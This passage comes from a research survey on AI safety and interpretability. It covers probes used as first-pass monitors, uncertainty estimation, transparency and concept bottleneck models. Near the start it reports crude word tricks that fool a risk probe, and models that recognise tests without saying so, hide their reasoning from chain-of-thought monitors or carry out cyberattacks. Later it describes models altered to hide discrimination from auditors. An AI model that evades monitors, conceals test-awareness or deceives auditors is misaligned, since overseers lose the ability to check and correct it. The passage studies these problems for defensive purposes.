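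McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter and sending a language model only the cases with the least certain scores. In one test, a fine-tuned monitor with eight billion parameters did as well checking 40% of the cases this way as it did checking all of them. The probe also improved with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used.

Some of the probe's mistakes were crude. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not once the team removed the word "emergency". Talk of "responsible money laundering" could make it miss a risky message. An attacker with access to the model's internals could probably find more reliable tricks. More fundamentally, the probe detects risky subjects rather than an intent to deceive, so it could miss a model that schemes in a conversation that looks entirely routine.

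### Interpretability in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain completely how neural networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier when it moved away from reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

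Anthropic made this change partly because developers can learn less from what models write down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so monitors that read activations matter more. Anthropic has also had to investigate serious misbehaviour by its models, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. The cause often depends on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

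A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a more open-ended method, developed at Anthropic. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activation. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

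Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but a person may still misread them, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a simpler technique that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

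## Uncertainty as a safety property

The probe for high-stakes conversations works as a first filter only if it is more likely to be wrong when its score is uncertain. Cambridge's machine learning researchers were working on how to make uncertainty estimates reliable long before the university had an alignment group.

### Many networks instead of one

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, though many other sets would fit the data about as well. Two networks can agree on every training example and still give opposite answers for a new input. A Bayesian neural network keeps the alternatives. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. The data turn this into a posterior, which favours weights that explain the data well. To predict an output *y* for an input *x*, the network averages over the posterior:

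*p*(*y* | *x*, data) = average of *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) over weights *w* drawn from *p*(*w* | data)

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so much of the research is about approximating it.

David MacKay, who spent most of his career at Cambridge, published a practical Bayesian framework for neural networks in 1992. Carl Rasmussen co-wrote a standard textbook on Gaussian processes, which put a probability distribution over functions instead of weights. For small datasets, researchers can often compute a Gaussian process exactly, and its error bars typically widen where there are no data. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams published a faster way to train Bayesian neural networks in 2015. Zoubin Ghahramani, before his moves to industry, helped bring these ideas into deep learning, and Richard Turner later helped show where the approximations fail.

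### Noise and ignorance

A model can be unsure because the world is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it hasn't learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). More data could reduce only the epistemic kind. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) maps both for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects and for things far from the camera. In one failure, the network missed a footpath, and only epistemic uncertainty rose there.

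A network can learn to estimate the noise without anyone labelling it. It outputs a prediction and a variance σ², and training minimises

error² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Suppose the prediction is off by 3. The loss is 4.5 if the network gave a variance of 1, about 1.6 if it gave 9, and about 2.35 if it gave 100. Training therefore pushes the variance towards the typical size of the squared error. But it can do this only for the kinds of input in the training data, and the variance may be far too small on other kinds. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty alone can't identify inputs unlike the training data.

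To separate the two kinds, researchers can compare several plausible networks. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, did this at CBL with a formula that *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces back to MacKay. It uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

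Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Then

epistemic uncertainty = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that a patient needs urgent care. If all four output 0.5, the average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference between the two, is 0. If they output 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each network's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A nurse who saw only the average could not distinguish the first case, where all four networks give even odds, from the second, where two of them must be badly wrong.

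Houlsby and colleagues used the measure for active learning, in which a model picks the examples that people should label next. A model that picks by total uncertainty can waste labels on noisy inputs. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) compared picking by total uncertainty with picking by epistemic uncertainty on three artificial problems. Using epistemic uncertainty gave clearly better predictions on two of them and made little difference on the third. The paper also found that the split between noise and ignorance depended on the approximation used. One approximation closely matched a slow reference method, but standard variational inference, described below, did not.

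### What calibration promises

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose half of a model's predictions carry 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, while the other half carry 60% confidence and 60% are right. The calibration error is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

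A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence informative. The hospital model was right about 95% of the time overall but did much worse on infants. If it attached 95% confidence to every ranking, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the figure would still mislead a nurse assessing a feverish baby. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any model that always reports its average accuracy.

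### Monte Carlo dropout

Bayesian networks were expensive, and most people who trained neural networks didn't use them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found a way to get uncertainty from networks that people were training anyway. Dropout is a common trick against overfitting. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, works as follows:

1. Train the network with dropout, which sets a random selection of its units to zero for each training example.
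2. Leave dropout on when the network is in use, although engineers normally switch it off.
3. Run the same input through the network many times, with a fresh random selection each time. Each run in effect uses a different network.
4. Average the outputs to get the prediction, and use their spread as the uncertainty. If the output is a quantity, such as a temperature, add the variance of the noise.

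Gal and Ghahramani justified the method mathematically by showing that dropout training approximately minimises the KL divergence between the distribution of networks that dropout generates and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes. Neither the network nor its training has to change. They used 1,000 runs to draw smooth plots, but ten gave a reasonable estimate, and a computer can do the runs in parallel.

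In one test, Gal and Ghahramani showed a network trained on handwritten digits a 1 at twelve stages of rotation. It labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. A single run could give the label 5 a very high score, but over 100 runs the scores for the middle images were scattered across nearly the whole range. The researchers suggested asking a person to label such images.

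Another network extrapolated a record of carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii. Far beyond the data, standard dropout gave a nonsensical value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong, but its error band was wide. The width depended partly on the type of unit in the network. With one common type, the band kept growing with distance from the data, and with another it levelled off. Choosing the second type therefore limits how uncertain the model can become, perhaps without the designer intending it.

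### The argument for safer cars

In 2017 a group in the Department of Engineering turned these methods into a safety argument. McAllister, Gal and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, began with a fatal crash the year before, in which an assisted driving system had mistaken the white side of a trailer for bright sky. The planning software then acted on that mistake as if it were a fact. Their argument has four premises:

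- Driving software is a chain of components for perception, prediction and decision, and an early error can cause a crash even if each component meets its own standard.
- Each component can estimate its own uncertainty well, including when it meets something unfamiliar.
- Each component can take in the uncertainty of the one before it and combine that with its own.
- The decision component can use the result to act more safely, for example by slowing down or sounding an alarm so that the passenger takes control.

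In one example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the road at a junction. The perception component sees the car but misses its indicator and its position in the turning lane.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose cars in the turning lane turn 90% of the time and other cars turn one time in 10,000. Suppose also that failing to slow for a turning car always causes a crash, and that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down. If the perception system passes on only its best guess, "not in the turning lane", the expected harm of driving on is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, compared with 1 for slowing down, so the car drives on. If the system also passes on a 30% chance that its guess is wrong, the probability of a turn is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.0001, or about 27%. The expected harm of driving on is then about 270, so the car slows down even though the system's best guess is still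 wrong.

The crash with the trailer supports the premise that errors spread. The other three are harder to defend.

### Too confident in the gaps

The most direct challenge to the premise that components can estimate their own uncertainty came from the same department. Foong, Burt, Turner and colleagues (2019) studied Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Variational inference picks the member of a simple family of distributions that comes closest to the posterior. The mean-field version treats the weights as independent and gives each one its own bell curve.

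A model that learns stopping distances from tests at 20 and 80 km/h should be less sure of its prediction at 50 km/h than at either tested speed. Foong and colleagues proved that a dropout network with one hidden layer can't behave this way if dropout isn't applied to the inputs, because the variance between two points never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. They proved a similar limit for mean-field networks along certain line segments, where the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. Changing the prior or the training can't remove these limits.

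The reason is easiest to see for dropout. With one hidden layer, the variance of the output is

Var(output) = sum over units of Var(*w*ᵢ) × activationᵢ² + Var(*b*)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight that connects unit *i* to the output and *b* is a constant the network adds. As the input moves along a line, each activation is zero on one side of some point and rises steadily on the other. Its square therefore curves upwards, and a sum of such curves can't have a hump in the middle. To get a hump, the weights would have to vary together so that their effects cancel out near the data, and the approximation treats them as independent.

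Exact Bayesian inference doesn't seem to have this fault. Foong and colleagues ran a slow but accurate sampling method and a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. Both were much less certain between two clusters of data than at the clusters.

The team also proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can produce almost any pattern of uncertainty, so deeper networks should do better. In practice, training didn't find the right patterns, and the deeper networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters. Even when the team started some networks with the correct hump in uncertainty, further training removed it.

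Selecting training examples by a model's uncertainty can work worse than selecting them at random. Foong and colleagues compared the two methods by selecting 50 examples from a dataset on ship propulsion, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. With a Gaussian process, selecting by uncertainty gave an error of 0.04, against 0.12 for random selection. But it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94 for one-layer mean-field networks, and from 0.22 to 0.69 for one-layer dropout networks. The best dropout result came with three hidden layers, where selecting by uncertainty reduced the error by about 10%.

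Gal and Ghahramani had also tested dropout on the ship propulsion dataset, one of ten they used, and it fitted the held-out data better than both rival methods. They had split the data at random, so most test points probably lay close to training points. Such a benchmark provides little evidence of how a method behaves in gaps in the training data.

The theorems matter most for problems with few inputs, whereas a camera image has many. Still, McAllister and colleagues had conceded that existing approximations can underestimate uncertainty because they assume too much independence, which is what went wrong here.

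### When the data shift

Better evidence for images comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google and DeepMind. They trained image classifiers on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. One of the methods, temperature scaling, adjusts a finished model's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. Each ensemble had ten networks. The table gives calibration errors on the distorted images from each collection.

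| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images but much less well on heavily distorted ones, so a developer who checks calibration only before release may learn little about how the model will behave later. Dropout helped, and ensembles usually helped more, with five networks giving most of the benefit of ten.

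Inputs that belonged to none of the known categories were harder still. With most of the methods, a digit classifier gave confident answers for images that weren't digits. In another test, networks trained on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria received a mixture of DNA from those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

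So uncertainty estimates give some warning of unfamiliar inputs, and the choice of method makes a large difference. Ensembles did best overall, but McAllister and colleagues argued that an ensemble's uncertainties can't necessarily be combined meaningfully along a chain of components.

### Passing uncertainty on and acting on it

McAllister and colleagues said little work existed on passing uncertainty from one component to the next, and they knew of none on how a prediction component should use uncertainty from the perception component. One option is to pass on many samples of what the scene might be, but that is hard in real time. It was also unclear how approximation errors build up along the chain. The junction example was hypothetical, and they reported no experiment in which passing on uncertainty prevented a crash.

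The car's decision also depends heavily on the first component, because later components can't restore uncertainty that is missing from its output. With the invented numbers, if perception gives the turning lane a probability of 1 in 2,000 instead of 30%, the expected cost of driving on is only about 0.55, and the car doesn't slow down.

Handing over control takes time as well. A typical laser scanner has a range of about 100 metres, which a car at 30 metres per second covers in 3.3 seconds. A passenger who has been reading is unlikely to look up, understand the scene and steer in that time. The car can slow down without the passenger's help, but someone must decide how cautious it should be. McAllister and colleagues point out that a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move.

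The premise is much more convincing where a delay does little harm. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a machine that sorts letters by postcode and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Those letters can safely wait. Whether people make good use of the uncertainty they are shown is a separate problem, which Cambridge researchers study in their work on trustworthy machine learning.

### Certain, and pursuing the wrong goal

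Even perfect estimates along the whole chain wouldn't show that a system has the right goal. The hospital model that put the sepsis patient last could have predicted, correctly and with complete confidence, that its order gave the shortest average wait. A Bayesian decision component chooses the action with the highest expected score on whatever measure its designers gave it. McAllister and colleagues mention that such measures are hard to specify without unintended consequences, but passing on uncertainty doesn't correct a bad measure.

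Goal misgeneralization is less clear-cut. Two rules, "get the coin" and "go right", fitted the CoinRun training levels equally well. An exact Bayesian learner whose prior allowed for both would keep both. Once the coin moved, the rules would lead to different actions, epistemic uncertainty would jump, and the agent could stop and ask. This is probably the best case for uncertainty as a tool for alignment.

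But this works only if the approximation keeps both rules. If every network in the sample has learned to go right because that rule is simpler, they will all agree and the uncertainty will be low. Ensembles of reward models failed this way when every member overrated the same answers. This may also be why CoinRun agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask for help asked only after making mistakes.

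### Do the methods scale to language models?

Ten runs of Monte Carlo dropout take about ten times the computation of one, and the network must have been trained with dropout. An ensemble of five needs five training runs and five times the storage, which is affordable for an image classifier but hardly affordable for a language model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Some researchers therefore apply Bayesian methods to only a small part of the model. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) applies them to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights, and reports better calibration. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) applies them to the router, the part of some language models that selects which sections of the network process each piece of text. This approach saves a lot of computation, but when Ovadia and colleagues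 applied variational inference only to the last layer of their image classifiers, the classifiers did no better than ordinary networks on distorted images.

Another approach is to ask one model the same question several times and see how much its answers vary. This also takes a lot of compute, and it doesn't separate noise from ignorance. A model asked to name a French city may give ten different answers and be right every time. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) do the sampling during training instead. They measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning, convert the result into a calibrated score, and use reinforcement learning to teach the model to state that score. The trained models were better calibrated than the baselines, including on tasks they had not seen in training.

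In 2025, Cambridge's Richard Turner worked with Krasheninnikov and Krueger on how a language model's activations encode when the model learned a fact. This information might help identify facts that deserve more doubt, but the experiments didn't test that use.

A more capable model isn't necessarily well calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models, all since superseded, on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All five were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, though GPT-5.2 wrote 26 times as much text as Claude. The paper also reports Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering "50%" to every question would score 0.25.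 Claude scored 0.227, and the other four scored between 0.339 and 0.433.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls the evidence on language models mixed. It also describes a mathematical limit on how much calibration can reduce fabrication, at least for arbitrary facts that appear rarely in the training data. A model that is perfectly calibrated at 60% confidence on the birthdays of obscure people would still get about four in ten wrong, and calibration alone wouldn't stop it from giving a date.

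## Trustworthy machine learning and the Alan Turing Institute

A good estimate of uncertainty helps only if the person who sees it responds sensibly. That depends partly on trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system itself. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the extent to which people can reasonably trust the system's outputs.

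People's trust in a system and its trustworthiness can change independently. A better-designed screen could make nurses trust the hospital model more without changing its rankings. If engineers corrected its errors on infants, the model would deserve more trust, but nurses who had stopped looking at it wouldn't know. Many people expect transparency to bring trust into line with trustworthiness, since someone who can see how a system works should be able to judge it. Adrian Weller thinks transparency often helps but can also mislead people or leave them worse off.

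### When transparency backfires

Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguishes the audience of an explanation from the people who benefit from it. When a bank explains why it refused a loan, the applicant can check the decision and challenge it. When a shopping site explains to a customer why it recommends a kettle, the explanation benefits the shop by helping it make the sale. Even if the explanation is true, the company can choose, from many true reasons, the one most likely to produce a click.

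People sometimes accept an empty reason almost as readily as a real one. Weller cites a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they said only that they had to make copies, which was true of everyone in the queue. Weller worries that a company could soothe its users with equally empty explanations. But when Langer and colleagues asked for a bigger favour, the empty reason worked no better than none, so someone who has just been refused a loan may be harder to soothe.

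Even accurate and useful information can leave everyone worse off. Weller's example is a road network that six cars have to cross by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where the delay is ten times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 plus the number of cars. Three cars take each route, and every driver's delay is

10 × 3 + (50 + 3) = 83

Now the drivers learn of a short link that lets them use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. Its delay is 10 plus the number of cars on it. A driver who tries it alone gets across in 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, so others follow. The traffic settles when two cars use the link and two stay on each of the old routes. Each narrow stretch then carries four cars, and every driver's delay is

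10 × 4 + (50 + 2) = 92

No driver can do better by switching back. The information was correct and each driver used it well, but they slowed each other down. The example applies when many people act on the same information and get in each other's way, not when a nurse reads an explanation of one patient's ranking.

Weller describes experiments by Levine and Schweitzer in which people trusted someone more after that person had told a lie meant to help them. Developers who measure success by how much users trust an assistant could therefore end up with one that tells comforting lies.

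Weller did not oppose transparency, which developers need to find faults and investigators need after a crash, but he warned against treating it as a goal in itself. If a driverless car passes demanding safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, he thought it might make sense to use the car even though nobody fully understands it. That argument relies on tests that predict what happens on the road, so it is weaker for language models that can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

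### Who gets the explanations

Laws and company principles often promise explanations to people affected by a decision. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at around 30 organisations to find out who actually received them. About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations used such tools. Most of those organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice in AI.

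The most popular explanations scored the importance of each input to a prediction. Companies often calculated these scores as Shapley values, an idea from game theory. Suppose the hospital model gives a patient a priority of 20 before it has any readings, 30 with only the pulse, 40 with only the temperature and 60 with both. If the pulse comes first, it adds 10 and the temperature then adds 30. If the temperature comes first, each adds 20. The Shapley values average over the possible orders:

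pulse = (10 + 20) / 2 = 15

temperature = (30 + 20) / 2 = 25

Together they account for the whole rise of 40. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to consider, so companies use approximations.

Bhatt and colleagues summarised eight uses of explanations in a table. Engineers were the audience for five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators were the audience for one each, with no borrowers, drivers or patients listed.

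The engineers often found the explanations useful. One company built software to recognise drivers' facial expressions, and heatmaps of the important parts of each image showed that its detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. The detector had learned this shortcut because people who smile also tend to raise their cheeks, and an engineer can see from such a heatmap what to fix.

Explanations for customers were harder to get right. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept returning the same few highly unusual drivers, regardless of the customer. A loan applicant can't act on an explanation that age accounted for 55% of the decision. It is more helpful to say that the lender would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more, but changes that are realistic for a particular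 person are difficult to compute. Some organisations also worried that detailed explanations could expose private training data.

The sample was small and not random, and organisations that join a body devoted to good practice probably take explanation more seriously than most. That makes it more striking that even they mostly kept explanations in-house. However, the interviews date from 2019 or earlier, so they can't show how companies explain language models today. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), a later review, adds that disclosure can shift the burden onto users who lack the training to understand it, and warns that companies can use disclosure to exploit users' trust.

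### A model that hides its unfairness

Botty Dimanov, Umang Bhatt, Mateja Jamnik and Weller showed in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020) that a model can discriminate even when a sensitive feature, such as sex, has a low importance score. They modified trained models so that several popular explanation methods gave a sensitive feature little importance. The modified models could still discriminate, and their accuracy hardly changed. An auditor who used importance scores to check a lender's model for discrimination could therefore miss it.

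A made-up formula shows how this is possible for methods that measure importance by a slope, meaning how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Let *s* be 0 for men and 1 for women, and suppose the model adds this amount to an applicant's score:

3*s*² − 2*s*³

The slope is 6*s* − 6*s*², which is zero at 0 and 1. A method that measures the slope for real applicants would therefore show no effect of sex, although every woman gets a full point more than an otherwise identical man. An auditor could catch this trick by changing the 0 to a 1 and rerunning the model, but Dimanov and colleagues got misleading results from more than one kind of method.

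Their result means that an explanation is poor evidence of fairness when the model's supplier would gain by deceiving the auditor, though it doesn't show that lenders do this. An auditor is harder to fool if they compare the model's decisions directly, for example by checking approval and error rates for men and women with similar finances. For that, the auditor needs data on applicants' sex, which a lender may not collect.

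### Showing people how unsure a model is

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached its answer without revealing that the model had too little information to give a reliable one. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) therefore argue that developers should tell people how uncertain a model is, as well as the reasons for its answer. The paper reviews research in several fields and reports no new experiment. Its running example is a model that helps doctors diagnose breast cancer. The model's training data may include few young patients, just as the hospital model's included few infants, and a doctor who saw high epistemic uncertainty could recognise the problem.

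The way a screen displays uncertainty can undo the benefit of showing it. Suppose a model predicts each patient's stage of cancer with a 95% interval. For many healthy patients the interval would include early cancer, so doctors might decide the model was too vague to be useful and override it every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a 50% interval, which covers the middle half of the probability, might suit this task better. The model's predictions would be no more certain than before, but doctors would probably trust them more. Doctors would also need to understand that the true answer should fall outside the narrower interval half the time.

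Cambridge researchers studied what people do when a system gives no clear sign of its uncertainty. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked participants, from undergraduates to professors, to prove university-level theorems with help from language models. Weller and Jamnik were the senior authors. Participants didn't know whether they were using OpenAI's InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. They rated each answer from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The researchers published 261 interactions.

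The correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.83, so people mostly found an answer helpful when they thought it was correct. But one participant gave a GPT-4 answer 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness because it was full of mistakes but mentioned the right theorem and outlined a correct proof. Others found correct answers too long-winded to be much use.

Before each problem, participants also said how confident they were that they could solve it alone. Some who had little confidence rated wrong answers as completely correct. This also matters for the correlation, which is based on participants' own ratings of correctness, because someone who can't spot a mistake may rate a bad proof highly on both scales. Collins and colleagues suggest having outside mathematicians rate the conversations too.

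The models' manner was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When participants pointed out a mistake, a model would often apologise and then repeat it. In one case, GPT-4 was right but apologised when asked about its certainty. Timothy Gowers, one of three mathematicians who tested GPT-4 at greater length, noticed that it tended to give an example first and justify it afterwards. When the example was wrong, the justification typically had flaws that were obvious to a trained mathematician but would be much less obvious to the students most likely to ask for help.

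Today's models are far better at mathematics, so the study is weak evidence of how often they make mistakes. But they are still difficult to check, and as they take on harder problems, more of their users will be in the same position as the unsure participants.

### Predictions built from named concepts

Most explanation methods are applied to a finished model, which may have no internal quantities that match the words people use. A probe can search for such quantities, but they may not be there. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained networks to use human concepts from the start. Their model for grading arthritis works in three steps:

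1. It takes an x-ray of a knee as its input.
2. A network turns the x-ray into ten numbers, one for each concept that radiologists use, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint.
3. A smaller network predicts the severity of the arthritis from those ten numbers alone.

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct the model's value for the bone spur, and the model then recalculates its prediction. Changing a concept also shows how much it affects the prediction, for example whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur.

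Koh and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, could train the two networks separately or together. In joint training, they minimised

prediction error + λ × (sum of the concept errors)

where a larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right. They used 36,369 x-rays, and for a second task 11,788 photographs of 200 species of bird, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The joint model's typical error on the x-rays was 0.418 of a grade, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On birds it was slightly worse, misidentifying 19.9% against 17.5%. It got only about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, whereas probes on an ordinary network got about 9% wrong. At first sight, then, the concepts cost very little accuracy.

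### One concept, nearly all the information

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, a mostly Cambridge team that included Bhatt, Jamnik and Weller, found reason to doubt that the models do. They retrained the x-ray model with one concept at a time, which should have made it much worse, since nobody can grade arthritis well from one symptom. For comparison, they also predicted severity from the radiologists' own value for each concept. The table gives the typical errors, with the range across the ten concepts.

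| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained jointly | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Networks trained separately | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than the concept's true value alone would allow. So the number labelled "bone spurs" must have contained much other information about the knee.

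A single number can carry this extra information. Suppose the hospital model's "fever" concept outputs 0.91 for a feverish patient with a sprain but 0.97 for a feverish patient with sepsis. Both count as a correct "yes", but the second network can learn to treat 0.97 as a sign of sepsis. A nurse who corrected the number to 1 would then also change the information about sepsis.

Training the networks separately avoids most of the problem, because the first network is never trained to help the second. The last row of the table also suggests how much corrections could help the separately trained model. Its second network is the same as in the model that uses the radiologists' values, so correcting all ten concepts would cut its error from 0.44 to 0.16.

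Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of each photograph affected the network's prediction of a bird concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. They conceded that the mapping methods might be at fault, but the training data probably contributed too. Koh and colleagues had given every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a network that recognised a crow could infer black wings without examining them.

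### Two vectors for each concept

Jamnik's group answered a different complaint, that people can rarely list every concept a task needs. If the list is incomplete, a strict bottleneck discards useful information. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room. For every input, their network produces two vectors (lists of numbers) per concept, *v*⁺ for when the concept is present and *v*⁻ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

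concept vector = *p* × *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) × *v*⁻

Suppose *v*⁺ is (4, 1), *v*⁻ is (0, 2) and the network gives the concept a probability *p* of 0.1. The mixture is (0.4, 1.9). An expert who can see that the concept is present sets *p* to 1, and the vector becomes (4, 1). During training, the team made such corrections at random a quarter of the time so that the model would learn to respond to them.

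Concept embeddings helped most when the concepts were incomplete. On one artificial dataset, they improved accuracy by up to 45% over models that use one number per concept. On photographs of celebrities, with only six concepts for 256 classes, models using them were 5% more accurate than a network trained without concepts. They were also more robust to a few mistaken corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this last advantage arises because even the wrong vector carries information useful for the task. But a model that can get the right answer from the wrong concept isn't relying on the concept alone. The embeddings improve accuracy by carrying extra information, the same problem that had led Margeloiu and colleagues to doubt the labels.

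Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, press this point. Training requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing anything else, and in the worst case one component could encode the whole input. They argue that embeddings may be even harder to interpret than single numbers because they have room for more. Their remedy adds a penalty to training. For a yes-or-no concept with one number *z*, it is proportional to

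(*z* − *t*)², where *t* is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent

Every patient with a fever should then get a value near 3, whatever else is wrong with them. This makes the label more accurate, but information missing from the list of concepts can no longer improve the prediction.

Jamnik's group found that the extra information also causes problems when conditions change. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested corrections on unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs with random noise. An expert can often still recognise the concepts in a noisy image, so corrections ought to be most valuable here. Yet embedding models remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, even after the researchers corrected every concept. The correction selects the right vector, but the noise has already distorted the numbers in it. Models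 with one number per concept didn't have this problem, because a correction replaces the number completely.

Their new model splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every input, and a part specific to the input:

vector = fixed part + (1 − *H*(*p*)) × specific part

*H* is the entropy of the concept's probability. The model keeps about 92% of the specific part when *p* is 0.99 and none of it when *p* is 0.5. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the design improved accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections. The design depends on the model producing probabilities closer to 0.5 when an input is unfamiliar. The team adjusted the probabilities after training to help with this, but Ovadia and colleagues found that a similar adjustment was much less effective on distorted images.

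A newer test suggests that the person making the corrections matters as much as the design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models classify invented robots using seven concepts. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after corrections to any of the concepts.

| Model | No corrections | Perfect corrections | Expert corrections | Language model's corrections |
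|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number per concept | 83.9% | 97.3% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| Concept embeddings | 86.4% | 95.9% | 90.9% | 87.5% |

Expert corrections achieved only about half the gain of perfect ones. The embeddings' early lead disappeared when the corrections were perfect. Another type of model gave every robot the same label and apparently scored 87.5%, so neither model in the table beat a constant guess until someone corrected it. Many researchers have simulated flawless experts, and they probably overstate how much a real one would help.

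### Cambridge and the Turing Institute

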